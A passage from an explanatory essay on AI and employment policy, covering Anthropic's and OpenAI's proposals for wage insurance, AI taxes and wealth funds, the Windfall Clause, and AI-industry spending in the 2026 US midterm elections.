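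McCrory's data count against the idea that AI was already replacing office workers wholesale, but they are a much weaker guide to 2030. He accepted that the effects could be far larger if AI began to automate innovation. METR's autumn findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research make that possibility more important, though faster AI research will affect most jobs only after employers adopt the results.

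Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, expects it to change mental work as cranes changed construction, where people still put up skyscrapers but no longer carry the steel. He also expects checking and supervising AI to take up a growing part of most jobs. His view fits the evidence so far better than Amodei's original warning does, but it would no longer fit if AI became good enough to check its own work.

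### Who would have to act

Amodei's June essay and Anthropic's framework, published with it, match policies to the level of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would improve its data, insure workers against a fall in wages and give people accounts invested in the growing economy. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and might limit how fast firms replace people. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government would need new taxes and long-term income support. Anthropic lists possible measures for this case, including a universal basic income and levies on AI use, but says it is not yet ready to recommend any.

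Unemployment is a convenient trigger because everybody understands it. But it could rise too late, since a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. Anthropic therefore wants governments to also watch wages and the share of national income that goes to workers.

In April, OpenAI published its own paper, which suggested a public wealth fund, taxes on automated work, a four-day week and benefits that expand automatically in a crisis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a share of AI's growth. OpenAI calls these ideas a starting point in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and offers research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in free use of its models. Tech Policy Press dismissed the paper as a "policymercial", partly because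 its section on new businesses states no role for government.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Could a lab do it alone? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI and jobs | Statistical agencies and labs | In part | The Census Bureau surveys firms, and Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude |
| Wage insurance and longer unemployment benefits | Congress and the states | No | Proposed |
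| Investment accounts for all adults | Congress | No, but it could donate shares | The government already funds accounts for newborns |
| Taxes on AI or automation | Congress | No | Proposed |
| Public wealth fund | Congress | It could give its own shares but not its rivals' | Proposed |
| Limits on the pace of job losses | Government | No | Anthropic would support them at about 10% unemployment |
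| Windfall Clause | The lab and its shareholders | Yes | No leading lab is known to have signed one |

Almost everything here depends on Congress. Anthropic itself writes that only governments can "comprehensively support workers through economic transition". In June 2026, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* described the many proposals then circulating as "a soup, not a plan", with the states beginning to take the lead.

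The accounts for newborns show how slowly some of these measures would work. The government puts in $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts will do nothing for people who lose their jobs soon.

A tax on the labs alone would not raise nearly enough either. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $151 billion a year at their current rate. A 10% levy on that would give each American about $44 a year. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost about 27 times the two companies' entire revenue. To pay for one, the government would have to tax the gains AI brings to the rest of the economy. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* points out that those gains are hard to measure because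 people and machines often do the work together. If an accountant uses Claude to handle twice as many clients, nobody can say exactly how much of the extra income comes from the AI.

A lab can do only a modest amount alone. In June, Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on AI and the economy, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (Huamani, 2026). A further $150 million programme brings the total to $350 million, a little more than a day and a half of Anthropic's current revenue. That would be about $25 for each of the 14 million workers in Goldman's upper estimate. The money is better spent on finding out which policies work. Wage insurance, for example, pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. It has done well in the United States but less well in Canada and Germany, so a careful trial could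 be worth far more than it costs.

Economists also disagree about whether governments should slow automation. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from an American think tank called the Economic Innovation Group, argues that officials can't predict which uses of AI will destroy jobs and which will create them. Its example is AT&T's introduction of mechanical switches. Many of the women working as telephone operators lost their jobs and did worse for years, but younger women found other work, so the essay recommends helping displaced workers and leaving the technology alone. That is good advice if AI affects a few occupations at a time, but if it affects most office work at once, fewer other employers will be hiring and the case for slowing down will be stronger.

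### The Windfall Clause

An older idea, which doesn't require a law, is for AI companies to promise, before they know which of them will succeed, to give away part of any extreme profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

A company might, for example, pledge a fifth of all profit above 1% of the world's yearly output. World output is about $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing until its profit passed $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue is about 7% of that threshold. A company with a profit of $2.2 trillion would owe $200 billion, or roughly $25 for each person on Earth.

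A lab could sign such a clause alone, because signing would cost nothing now and would not slow the lab down. If every lab signed, they might race less hard, since winning would be worth less. The promise costs a lab least while extreme profits still look unlikely. That time may be passing, because investors who value a lab at more than a trillion dollars are partly paying for the chance of such profits.

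The clause would do little for workers in the meantime. Millions of people could lose their jobs without any single lab becoming that profitable, especially if competition kept prices low. The gains would then go to the firms that use AI and to their customers.

A lab might also break a promise to share its profits. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI was still making losses, so the nonprofit had never received anything under the cap. The nonprofit's remaining stake is now worth about $300 billion on paper, which shows that a lab can set aside enormous wealth without a new tax. But voters have no say in how the nonprofit spends it.

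### Money in elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is less than half a day's revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the industry could afford to give far more.

Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). There are two rival networks. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman supports, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First wants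 stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift for other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

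The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for both sides is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

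The industry then mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest amount for a competitive race, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The industry was not entirely responsible for the losses, since it was a good year for Democrats and most of the defeated candidates in close races were Republicans.

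Employees also limited one donor's political spending. Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, but he later backed away from part of the pledge, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes this to pressure from OpenAI's staff.

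### Too little influence, or too much?

Some people worry that labs can't do enough to soften the disruption they cause, and others worry that labs' money gives them too much power over the rules. Both can be right, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. A new system of wage insurance needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, while an industry that wants no new rules needs to win over only one of the three.

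The money may still have bought influence despite the failures in November. Donations to candidates in safe seats can secure a hearing later, and an $8 million campaign against one state lawmaker may discourage others from writing similar laws. Campaign Legal Center believes the industry gained influence over policy through its earlier gifts to President Trump's side. This is hard to prove because the administration already favoured fast development. The group also campaigns for stricter rules on political money, so it has a stake in the claim.

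The labs' useful advice is hard to separate from their self-interest. The labs know more than officials about what their models will soon be able to do, and Amodei's warnings gave governments time to prepare. Digital Watch warns that rules the leading companies help draft may also protect those companies by raising costs for smaller competitors. Governments could depend less on the labs by collecting their own data on AI and jobs, which Anthropic also recommends.

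Workers may have more influence than expected. Leicht notes in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that a union of American dockworkers stopped the automation of ports, even though they were few and worked in only a handful of places. Office workers are richer, more numerous and spread across the country. China's government has already delayed driverless cars, partly to protect taxi drivers, according to The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation*. A lab that ignores people who lose their jobs may therefore face much harsher rules than the ones it lobbied against.

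That pressure might not last. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an extreme case in which AI and robots can do nearly all work. Their owners would then have little reason to support a basic income, because they would no longer need workers or the schools that train them. This is the economic side of the gradual loss of human influence. A lab's offer to pay more tax is therefore most useful if Congress makes it law while companies still need their employees.
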